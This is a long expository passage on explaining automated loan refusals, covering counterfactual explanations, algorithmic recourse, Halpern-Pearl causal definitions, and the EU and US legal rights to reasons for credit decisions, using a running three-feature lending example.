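If the lender tells the applicant that income and debt each have a share of −1/2, and that it compared her with an approved applicant of similar age, she has a true account of why their results differed. She still does not know how the features combined, or that being further from retirement could have made up for either her income or her debt. If the lender leaves out the comparison, she may well conclude that age played no part in the decision. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers know which assumptions the numbers depend on. If the lender's letter also stated these assumptions, she could at least ask for a different comparison.

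Shortening a correct attribution can also leave out nearly everything. When the 400-word film review is compared with a blank one, each word's share is its weight, so reasonable methods need not give different results. But no word has a weight above 0.5, so a list of the five strongest positive words would account for at most 2.5 of the +40 contributed by all the positive words.

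## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. From one, the refused applicant could learn how many things would have to change before the lender approved her, which she couldn't learn from her shares of −1/3. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving one to everybody who receives an automated decision, good or bad. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000.

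The applicant got identical shares under three different loan rules, but the rules have different counterfactuals.

| The lender approves applicants with | Smallest changes that would get her the loan | Sufficient reasons for refusing her |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 1 | I alone, D alone or A alone | I, D and A together |
| At least two 1s (the actual rule) | I and D, I and A, or D and A | I and D, I and A, or D and A |
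| Three 1s | I, D and A together | I alone, D alone or A alone |

*Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) contrasts the two kinds of explanation in the table. A counterfactual changes just enough inputs to alter the decision, whereas a sufficient reason is a set of inputs just large enough to guarantee the decision when they are held fixed. The two lists happen to match under the lender's actual rule, but not under the other two.

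### Finding the closest approved case

Many different changes could reverse a decision, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Wachter and colleagues take one from philosophy. In a well-known account, we judge what would have happened if an applicant's income had been higher by considering the closest possible world in which it is higher, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. Wachter and colleagues measure closeness as a distance between two lists of features, and search for the list nearest to the applicant's that gets the desired result.

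Let x be the applicant's features, x′ an altered version of them, f(x′) the model's score for the altered version, y′ the score she needs and d the distance. The search looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes changing the applicant's features. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. When λ is small, the best x′ may be her original features, because leaving them unchanged makes the second penalty zero. As λ grows, missing the score is penalized more heavily, until the best x′ is the one closest to her original features among those that reach the score.

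*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) points out that the search may fail by settling in a *local minimum*, where every small step makes the result worse although a better one exists further away. The paper calls stability a major concern for this way of generating counterfactuals. For linear models, it shows how to replace the search with a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve exactly.

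The distance has to compare unlike things, such as pounds of income and years of age. Wachter and colleagues use

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over all features k, and MADₖ is the feature's *median absolute deviation*. To calculate it, an analyst finds the feature's median in the training records, measures how far each record is from that median, and takes the median of these distances. Suppose that five past borrowers had incomes of 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The median is 30,000, the distances from it are 10,000, 5,000, 0, 10,000 and 50,000, and so the MAD is 10,000. If the MAD for debt is 2,000, earning 10,000 more counts as the same size of change as owing 2,000 less. The one very high income has little effect on this measure, though it would greatly increase the standard deviation.

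Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations. Suppose an applicant's score must rise by 1. One MAD of extra income raises it by 0.5, and one MAD less debt raises it by 0.4. The smallest change is then two MADs of extra income, with no change to debt. Adding up squared changes instead would give about 1.2 MADs more income and 1.0 MAD less debt, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two smaller ones. A lender can explain the first answer more easily in a letter.

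Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, their score on the law-school admission test and their race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With the MAD distance, the earlier grades never had to change. For three of the five students whose results they print, a different test score was enough. For the other two, the network would have predicted average grades if their test scores had been higher and they had been white. When race could take any numerical value, the search returned values such as 0.1, which don't correspond to any race, so the researchers also ran a version that allowed only 0 or 1.

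The closest case may also be unrealistic in less obvious ways. Researchers had already used the same kind of search to find *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that make a network label it as something else. Wachter and colleagues say these perturbations are counterfactuals under a different name. They think the network mislabels the altered picture because the picture lies slightly outside the range of real ones, and they say that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for images.

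One remedy is to penalize unrealistic cases. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a penalty based on an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress records and then rebuild them. An autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar records badly. If an altered applicant's record changes a lot when rebuilt, it is probably unlike any of the real records, and the penalty steers the search away from it.

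### Whether the model has to be opened

Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could comprehensibly explain the logic of a network with ten million parameters. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it only shows how the decision depends on facts about the person. An applicant can use it without understanding the network, and a lender can give it to her without revealing a trade secret.

That is true of the person who receives the explanation, but less true of whoever produces it. The search is efficient because software can use the network's parameters to calculate exactly how the score changes when each feature changes slightly. An outsider who can only submit cases and see the results has to estimate these changes from many trials. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* adds that the MAD distance requires the training data, so an outsider cannot use it without the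 lender's records. The lender can therefore keep its model closed to everyone else, but to produce the explanation it needs either the model's parameters or a great many trial runs.

Wachter and colleagues also call counterfactuals simple to compute. Their search usually finds a small change quickly, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for neural networks. In practice, an applicant gets a change that would reverse the decision, though a smaller one might exist. She could confirm that the change works if the lender let her submit one altered application.

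### The refused applicant's three answers

The lender's rule is so small that no search is necessary. The applicant has three 0s and needs two 1s, so the lender could tell her any of the following:

- If you had had sufficient income and low debt, we would have approved the loan.
- If you had had sufficient income and more than ten years to retirement, we would have approved the loan.
- If you had had low debt and more than ten years to retirement, we would have approved the loan.

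Each statement is true and changes two features, so counting the changes gives the lender no reason to prefer one. The MAD distance doesn't help either. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* notes that it is inappropriate for yes/no features because their MAD is zero. For example, if 80 of 100 past borrowers had low debt, the median is 1 and 80 of the distances from it are 0, so the median distance, which is the MAD, is also 0. The formula would then divide by zero. The only exception is a feature that splits the records exactly in half.

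For one family of models, the paper suggests dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation instead. For a yes/no feature with a share p of 1s, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose that 50 per cent of past borrowers had sufficient income, 80 per cent had low debt and 90 per cent had more than ten years to retirement. The standard deviations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so changing income counts as a distance of 2, changing debt as 2.5 and changing age as 3.3. The lender would tell the applicant about her income and debt, the pair with the smallest total distance, 4.5. If the percentages for income and age were swapped, it would tell her about her debt and age. The rule and the applicant are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the other borrowers.

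How much she can learn also depends on how many of the statements she receives. From the first one alone, she cannot tell whether the lender considers age, because a rule that approved everybody with sufficient income and low debt would produce the same statement. She can work out the whole rule if she receives all three, the lender tells her that no smaller change would have worked, and she assumes that an extra 1 never counts against anyone. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which is good advice for a rule like this. The lender with 21 features would find it harder to follow, because an applicant with all 0s has hundreds of thousands of smallest changes, and any handful would be arbitrary.

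### Three aims for one statement

Wachter and colleagues want a counterfactual to help a person understand why the decision was reached, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she would have to change to get a different result from the current model. Sometimes a single statement does all three. In the earlier example, the applicant's only 1 was for low debt, because a clerk had recorded her income wrongly. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with sufficient income, she learns what counted against her, sees that the record is wrong, and knows what to correct before she applies again.

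But the lender could instead have told her that she would have got the loan if she had been more than ten years from retirement. That explanation is also true and also changes only one fact, but it gives her no hint of the clerk's mistake. A counterfactual helps someone contest a decision only if it mentions the fact that is wrong or that the lender had no right to use.

Wachter and colleagues point out that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, as it did for two of the law students, then the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores race, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Likewise, the statement about income and debt is no evidence that the lender ignored the applicant's age. For finding systematic bias, they expect large-scale statistics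 to work better than explanations of individual decisions.

The different aims also call for different assumptions about how features are related. The method treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because they want people to be able to check their data for errors, and a clerk who mistypes an income does not also change the debt. The assumption is much worse for advice, since a real change in one feature often changes others. A patient could not, for example, follow a medical system's advice to gain weight while lowering her body-mass index.

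The sharpest conflict is between understanding and recourse. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank's model rejecting a 65-year-old's loan application. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age weighed most in the decision and that the age counterfactual was the closer of the two.

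The retirement counterfactual helps the applicant understand the refusal, but the applicant cannot act on it by becoming younger. The debt counterfactual gives the applicant something to change but omits the feature that mattered most. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree with earlier writers who distinguish explanations from recommendations, and they classify the debt counterfactual as a recommendation, which fairly describes its purpose. But it is as true of the model as the retirement counterfactual, and it does explain something, because it shows that the applicant's age was not an absolute bar.

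### The case for recourse

According to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020 that recourse supports "temporally extended agency", the ability to make plans and carry them out over time. People pursue large goals through smaller plans that depend on each other. Somebody who wants to buy a house in three years has to decide now whether to save, change jobs or pay off a credit card, and she can't decide well unless she knows how lenders will respond. Recourse gives her that knowledge. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that a person who has recourse could also reverse unwelcome decisions in a range of other circumstances.

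This resembles Vaassen's argument about the student who could not plan for a government job, but recourse is more specific because it tells one person which steps would work for her. If she is willing to work longer hours but not to move house, the software can also search only for changes that involve longer hours.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that understanding also helps people plan, because it is useful to know which possibilities are closed. In their own example, this is only a partial answer. If the bank gave the 65-year-old only the retirement counterfactual, the applicant would naturally conclude that there was no point in trying again. In fact, the applicant could still get a loan by reducing debt and earning more.

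### The case for putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object first that advice can shift responsibility from the institution to the person. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke safety rules by using flammable materials. Perhaps the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountains. The tenants could act on this in their next flats, but a landlord who offered it as the explanation would be hiding his own fault. Similarly, advice about debt directs the 65-year-old's attention to their own finances, while the retirement counterfactual raises the question of whether the bank should use age at all.

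The comparison works only if the bank is at fault in some way. If its use of age is lawful and well founded, the advice hides no fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that recourse assumes the system is fair and reliable, and that documented bias in such systems gives us reason not to assume this. Because a refused applicant usually can't tell whether her lender's model is fair, their argument is a good reason to give her more than advice.

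They also argue that advice depends on unstated assumptions about people's lives. Software may estimate how hard a change is from how common it is, although another degree is much harder to get for someone with no free time or money. A letter may recommend paying off $50,000 without considering how long that would take the applicant. Advice to cut inessential spending requires someone to decide what is inessential, such as whether a particular family's donations to its church count. Telling a teacher that they would have got the loan as an engineer ignores any obstacles to becoming one. A last objection, which applies to counterfactuals of every kind, is that a company can search among the many available for one that suits it.

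On their alternative view, an explanation should first identify the core reasons for a decision and help the person work out what would have happened if things had been different. It may include changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger, if the model treats age as something that can vary. They separate finding these reasons from presenting them clearly. A user study can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it identifies what the decision depended on.

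Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't provide a method for finding the core reasons, but they make two suggestions. The first is to collect counterfactuals for many different people and keep the features that appear consistently. This would find the features that generally affect the model's decisions, which may not be the ones that decided a particular case. The second is to use closeness to the decision boundary, though they accept that people disagree about how to measure it.

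Their example also makes the choice easier than it often is by assuming that one feature mattered most. Under the three-feature rule, income, debt and age count equally. The core reason for the refusal is that the applicant had fewer than two 1s, and no single counterfactual captures that.

If a lender uses a small rule, it can give the applicant both the rule and advice in a few lines. With a large network, it has to leave out nearly everything, so it must decide whether to prioritize reasons or advice. An applicant who accepts the decision mainly needs advice, but one who suspects that the lender has treated her unfairly needs the reasons. Advice chosen because it is easy to follow will often leave out the feature she suspects, since she can't change characteristics such as her age, sex or race.

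### When advice stops working

A person may take months to follow advice, and by then it may no longer work, for reasons outside her control. The counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues propose describe only what would satisfy the current model. If the refused applicant pays off her debt and finds a better-paid job, she will be approved under both the three-feature rule and the equally accurate income-only rule. If she instead pays off her debt because a planned change to how she draws her pension will leave her more than ten years from retirement, a switch to the income-only rule would make her effort useless. The lender could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changes models.

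Even if the model never changes, no attribution method can always satisfy two reasonable demands, as Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2023). First, whenever a person could get a better result through a limited change, the attribution should point towards such a change. Second, the attribution should be *robust*, which means that a very small difference between two people should not produce a large difference between their attributions.

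An example with one feature shows why the demands conflict. Suppose a lender gives subsidised loans to people who earn less than 20,000 and ordinary loans to people who earn more than 40,000, and refuses everyone in between. Applicants can raise or lower their income by up to 12,000. Someone who earns 21,000 can get a loan only by earning less, so the attribution for income should be negative. It should be positive for someone who earns 39,000, who can get a loan only by earning more. If the attribution changes smoothly as income rises, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point could also get a loan, because nobody in the refused group is more than about 10,000 away from qualifying, but an attribution of zero doesn't show whether to earn more or less.

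The attribution could instead jump from negative to positive at, say, 30,000, but then two people whose incomes differed by a pound would receive opposite advice. The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, which describe how to change the input. Fokkema and colleagues discuss one way to avoid the problem, which is to report several options at once, so that the person at 30,000 is told that changing their income in either direction would work. Even without this, both people get advice that works, though it looks inconsistent, so the theorem is a weaker objection to recourse than to the view that every good explanation must be robust.

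Advice may also fail because many people follow it, a problem König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Suppose a lender finds that people who use a budgeting app repay more often, and approves any group of applicants whose repayment rate is at least 80 per cent. Of 1,000 app users, 900 repay. Of 1,000 people without the app, only 600 do, so the lender refuses them and truthfully says that it would have approved them if they had used the app. They all install it, but it does not make them any better at repaying. The lender now has 2,000 app users, of whom 1,500 would repay. That is 75 per cent, so once the lender retrains its model on the new records, it refuses all of them, including the 1,000 who had used the app from the start.

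The advice would have held up much better if it had recommended something that makes people more likely to repay, such as reducing their debts. König and colleagues warn against using standard counterfactual explanations for recourse, and recommend limiting advice to features that cause the outcome the lender is trying to predict. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly distinguish between changing the model's prediction and changing the outcome it predicts. Advice that changes only the prediction helps applicants get approved without making them more likely to repay, so a lender has good reason to stop honouring it.

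### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Wachter and colleagues argued in their proposal that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people no binding right to have an individual decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues read this as information about how the system works in general. They offered counterfactuals partly as explanations that companies could provide voluntarily.

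In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the same words more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet was found to have infringed the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made in their own case, and that the explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

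CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice, but does not have to hand over its algorithm. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

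The court also said that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the court presented it as one possibility and left the assessment to the Austrian court. It added that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. If the lender told the refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with sufficient income and low debt, she would learn how different data would have changed the result. But this arguably would not let her understand which data the system used, because she would not learn that it had used her age.

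Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right. If a decision has legal effects or affects a person to a similar degree, that person can ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated ones. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* confirms that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Article 86 should eventually cover decisions by a loan officer who relies on a model's score.

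Whether it covers her now is less certain. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The postponement affects the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus did not move its date, and on a plain reading it has applied since August.

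However, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no credit model is legally high-risk, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed specific sections but not Article 86. The wording allows either argument, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated decision. The GDPR may change too, since a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*.

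### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning was common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what the factor has to do with creditworthiness. The duty also applies to lenders whose models are hard to interpret.

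This duty is closer to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's understanding-first view than to recourse. A US bank that refused their 65-year-old could not send only the debt counterfactual, because age was the principal reason. But the commentary also says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The applicant under the three-feature rule could therefore receive a letter listing her income, her debt and her nearness to retirement. She would know every factor the lender used, but not that changing two of them would have been enough.

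## Causal explanations: which facts made the difference

Counterfactual explanations treat an applicant's features as if each could change without affecting the others. But an applicant who finds a better-paid job may use the extra money to pay off her debt. To know what would have happened if her income had been higher, we need to know which features affect which.

### Interventions and structural equations

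In Kroll's example, well-dressed borrowers repay more often, but giving an applicant a suit would not make her more likely to repay. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this kind of test. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X from outside, while leaving the other causes of Y alone, would change Y or the chance of Y. Such a change is called an *intervention*.

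A causal model expresses this in equations. Each variable that depends on others has a *structural equation*, which computes its value from its direct causes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe people who save 30 per cent of their salary towards a home:

savings := 0.3 × salary + u.

Here u stands for everything else that affects one person's savings, such as a gift from a relative. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the other way round. A *causal graph* shows the same dependence as an arrow from salary to savings, without the numbers.

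Pearl represents an intervention by replacing the equation for the variable that somebody changes with the new value. If a relative brings a woman's savings up to exactly $30,000, the equation for savings no longer applies, and her salary stays the same. If her salary rises instead, the equation still applies, so her savings rise too.

The equations can also show what would have happened to one particular person. Suppose she earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. The first step is to work out her own u from these facts, which gives 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. The second is to set her salary to, say, $85,000. The third is to recompute her savings with the same u, which gives 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction.

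None of this requires looking inside a network. Vaassen points out that a fact can be a cause of an algorithm's decision even if nothing in the code explicitly represents it. Similarly, people know that a volume switch makes the music louder even if they don't understand the electronics.

### Causes of the decision and causes of default

A lender's model predicts whether an applicant will default, but the factors that caused it to refuse her may be completely different from those that would cause her to default. The budgeting app, for instance, got people approved without making them more likely to repay. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) distinguishes causation within a machine-learning model from causation in the part of the world that the model represents.

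The causes of a model's decision are much easier to establish than the causes of default. Anyone who can run the model can change one input, keep the others fixed and see how the output changes, so the model serves as its own structural equation. A lender can't test the causes of default this way, because it can't make the same borrower ten years younger and lend to her again. The causes of default still matter to an applicant who wants a justification, because she may think it unfair to count her age if age is only correlated with whatever makes people default. But the model's rule caused the refusal, whether or not that rule reflects what causes default.

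### Which features caused the refusal?

The simplest test for a cause is the *but-for* test, which lawyers also use. A fact passes if the event would not have happened without it. No single change would have got the refused applicant her loan, so none of her features is a but-for cause of the refusal.

It would be odd to conclude that nothing about her caused it. Halpern (2015) discusses a forest fire with the same structure in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the forest would still have burned if only the other had happened.

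Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition deals with this by letting us change other facts before we apply the test. A fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- After some change to other variables, altering the fact would alter the outcome. If the fact stays as it was, the outcome must survive that change, including any part of it made on its own.
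- The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, as Halpern remarks, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette was.

To test whether the applicant's income was a cause of the refusal, we can suppose that her debt was low. The lender would then have approved her if her income was sufficient, but not otherwise. With her actual income, the lender refuses her whether or not we change her debt. Her income was therefore a cause of the refusal, and the same argument shows that her debt and her age were causes too.

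Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter, because it lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. If her debt and age stay at 0, changing her income makes no difference, so her income alone was not a cause. Changing both her income and debt would have got her the loan, but changing either alone would not, so the pair was a cause. The other two pairs were also causes, so each feature is only part of a cause. The three pairs match the three smallest changes that would have reversed the decision.

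The applicant learns more from the stricter 2015 definition. Suppose again that the lender's rule had required only one 1, or all three. Under the 2005 definition, each of her features would still be a cause, just as each had the same Shapley share under all three rules. Under the 2015 definition, the causes would be single features if the rule required one 1, pairs under the actual rule, and all three features together if it required three.

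Halpern has other reasons for the change. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote caused the man to survive, because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, it is at most part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. But the stricter definition also makes the lightning only part of a cause of the fire, while most people would call it a cause. Halpern says he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and he judges them by how useful they are.

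The verdict can also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest model that record whether the fire came from lightning only, from the match only or from both. Lightning then becomes a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, because the analyst can hold "match only" at its actual value, "no", and there is then no fire in the model without the lightning. A lender that recorded which combination of 0s led to each refusal could make each of the applicant's features a cause in the same way. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that causality must involve more than the structural equations, and proposed adding information about what is normal.

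### Do counterfactual explanations identify causes?

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of the field, found only one method that used Pearl's causal models to produce counterfactuals for any kind of machine-learning model. Baron reports that the review left it unclear whether ordinary counterfactual explanations give people causal understanding. He argues that they do, but that this understanding may be incomplete.

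Baron tests them with Woodward's definition. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y, or the probability of Y, while all the other variables stay fixed at some value. Baron takes "fixed" to mean fixed at their actual values. On that reading, no feature of the refused applicant is a cause by itself. If we can fix the other features at different values, each feature is a cause by itself. The two readings differ much as Halpern's two definitions do.

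Baron handles cases like hers by letting one variable stand for several features. If "income and debt" is a single variable, intervening on it gets her the loan, so the two features together are a cause and each is part of that cause. This works for every correct counterfactual explanation, however many features it changes, so an applicant who receives one can be sure she has learned at least one cause of the decision.

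A person who is told only the smallest change that would have reversed a decision can't be sure she has learned all of its causes. In Baron's example, a bank refuses Alex a loan, and he suspects that the model used his race. Changing his race alone might reverse the decision. But if a small rise in income would also reverse it, and the bank's measure of distance counts that as the smaller change, the explanation will mention only income. Race might also matter only in combination with income, which is even easier to miss. Alex needs a complete list of causes before he can decide whether a costly challenge is worthwhile.

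Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first contains every cause of the decision, to help Alex understand and contest the refusal. To compile it, software takes each feature and each group of features in turn, holds the rest fixed, and tries other values until the outcome changes or no values remain. The second list contains ordinary counterfactuals, chosen because Alex could act on them, to help him plan. Baron suggests putting the list of causes into a searchable database, since it may be too long to read, and admits that nobody has yet shown that software could compute it efficiently.

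That is a serious difficulty, because such searches can take far too long for a large network. Even under the 21-feature rule, the list for an applicant with all 0s would have hundreds of thousands of entries, though she could at least use a database to check whether a given feature appears in any of them.

The proposal also needs a correction. Baron counts a feature as part of a cause if it is not a cause alone but is one together with others. Suppose the model ignores race, and more income would have got Alex the loan. Changing his race and his income together would also have reversed the decision, so race would be listed as part of a cause, giving Alex a false reason to sue. Halpern's condition that a cause have no superfluous parts would remove race from the list.

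### When a higher income pays off the debt

So far the applicant's features have been independent inputs, which is right for finding out what the model responded to. But she may ask whether she would have got the loan if she had earned more over the past few years. Suppose that she would have used the money to pay off her debt. The structural equation for debt is then

D := 1 if I = 1, and otherwise whatever it would have been anyway.

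If we set her income to 1, her debt also becomes 1, and she has the two 1s she needs. Her income alone is now a but-for cause of the refusal, because raising it would have been enough to change the decision. Paying off the debt with a gift would not have been enough, because it would not have raised her income.

| Test | Causes if the features are independent | Causes if income pays off the debt |
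|---|---|---|
| But-for, one feature at a time | None | Income |
| 2005 definition | Income; debt; age | Income; debt; age |
| 2015 definition | Income and debt; income and age; debt and age | Income; debt and age |

The lender's rule and the applicant's record are the same in both columns, but the statement "with sufficient income, you would have got the loan" is false in the first and true in the second, because she would have used the money differently. This kind of explanation therefore depends on the causal graph, and whoever draws the graph has some control over which facts appear as causes.

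Both columns can be useful to her. The first describes how the lender's rule treated the data it received. The second traces the refusal to events in her life, which the lender may know little about.

### Recourse as intervention

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera apply this reasoning to advice. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. A woman with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. A standard counterfactual explanation would suggest earning $25,000 more or saving $5,000 more. But a $10,000 raise would also increase her savings to $28,000, bringing her total to exactly $225,000.

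They call their method recourse through minimal interventions. It looks for the set of actions that would lead to approval with the least effort, taking into account all the consequences of those actions, whereas a standard method looks for the nearest approved person. By their measure, the salary rise takes her about half as much effort as the extra saving. But the equation leaves out time. A pay rise doesn't add $3,000 to a bank account on the day it starts, so a lender would also have to tell her how long to wait.

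Advice that ignores the consequences of following it can also fail completely. Suppose an applicant under the three-feature rule has low debt but insufficient income and is close to retirement. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with sufficient income. She borrows heavily to pay for a training course and gets a better job, but her debt is now high, so she still has only one feature in her favour and would be refused again. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting directly on a counterfactual explanation generally gives a person the features it describes only if the changed features have no effect on any others.

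A causal model also allows finer distinctions about what people can do. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when they save more, so advice to save more can take that rise into account. Some actions add to what is already happening instead of replacing it, as when someone borrows from family and continues to save from her salary. One action may also change several features. For example, a new job can raise a person's income and reset their length of employment to zero.

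Karimi and colleagues tried the method on a German dataset of credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom a model had classified as a risky customer, the standard method's advice was to wait six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavourable decisions, following the standard advice took on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

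These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers estimated the equations from the records and then used the same equations to judge the advice. No one actually followed the advice. The researchers also prove that their best action never requires more effort than a feasible action taken from a counterfactual explanation, so only the size of the difference was in doubt. They acknowledge that the method needs the true causal model, both graph and equations, and that people rarely know it.

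### What data leave open about one person

More data will not always solve this problem. Suppose researchers take 200 people with insufficient income, choose 100 at random and raise their incomes to a sufficient level. A year later, 75 of these have low debt, compared with 50 of the 100 whose incomes stayed the same. The experiment shows that extra income reduces debt on average, but not what it would have done for the refused applicant, because at least two different populations would produce the same result.

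| How a person responds | Number per 100, first population | Number per 100, second population |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt with or without the extra income | 50 | 25 |
| Low debt only with the extra income | 25 | 50 |
| Low debt only without it | 0 | 25 |
| High debt with or without it | 25 | 0 |

In both populations, 50 people in every 100 have low debt without the extra income, and 75 have low debt with it. In the second population, some people respond to a higher income by taking on a large mortgage. The refused applicant has insufficient income and high debt, so she belongs in the second or fourth row. In the first population, half of the people like her would have paid off their debts with the extra income, and in the second all of them would. Her chance of getting the loan with a higher income could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. A larger experiment would not narrow this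 range, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the extra income.

Further assumptions help a little. If extra income never leads anyone into debt, the third row must be empty, and only the first population is possible. She would then know that her chance was even, but not which half she belonged to.

In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe two causal models with the same graph that give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different answers about what would have happened to one individual. They conclude that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work unless they know the true equations, whatever data they have. Even the true equations may not be enough, because the facts about a person sometimes fit several values of u, the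 unobserved background factors.

They propose two ways to give advice under this uncertainty. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that the unknown influences add to the known ones and follow a bell curve. The other drops that assumption and estimates the average effect of an action on people who share all the features that the action cannot affect. Both need the causal graph and assume that no hidden factor influences more than one variable.

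Karimi and colleagues tested these methods on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true equations. With one type of lending model, advice based on a single fitted linear equation for each feature would have worked for 19 per cent of applicants. Averaging over equations raised this to 100 per cent, and one version of the group method achieved 94 per cent. The safer advice required larger changes, with average sizes of 18.0 and 23.7 on the study's scale, compared with 15.4 for the single equations. When the lending model was a neural network, the single equations worked for 80 per cent.

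The group method is reasonable for advice, particularly if the unknown influences may change before a person applies again. It is less suitable for explaining a past refusal, because the applicant would learn only that extra income usually helps people like her. That could be true even if extra income would not have helped her because she would have spent it all on holidays.

This uncertainty is about which inputs she would have had if her life had gone differently. The lender can still find out what its model would have decided for any set of inputs by running the model on them.

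### Changing someone's gender or race

Systems that give advice can treat gender and race as fixed, since no lender will recommend changing them. But an applicant who suspects discrimination may want to know whether she would have got the loan if she had been a man.

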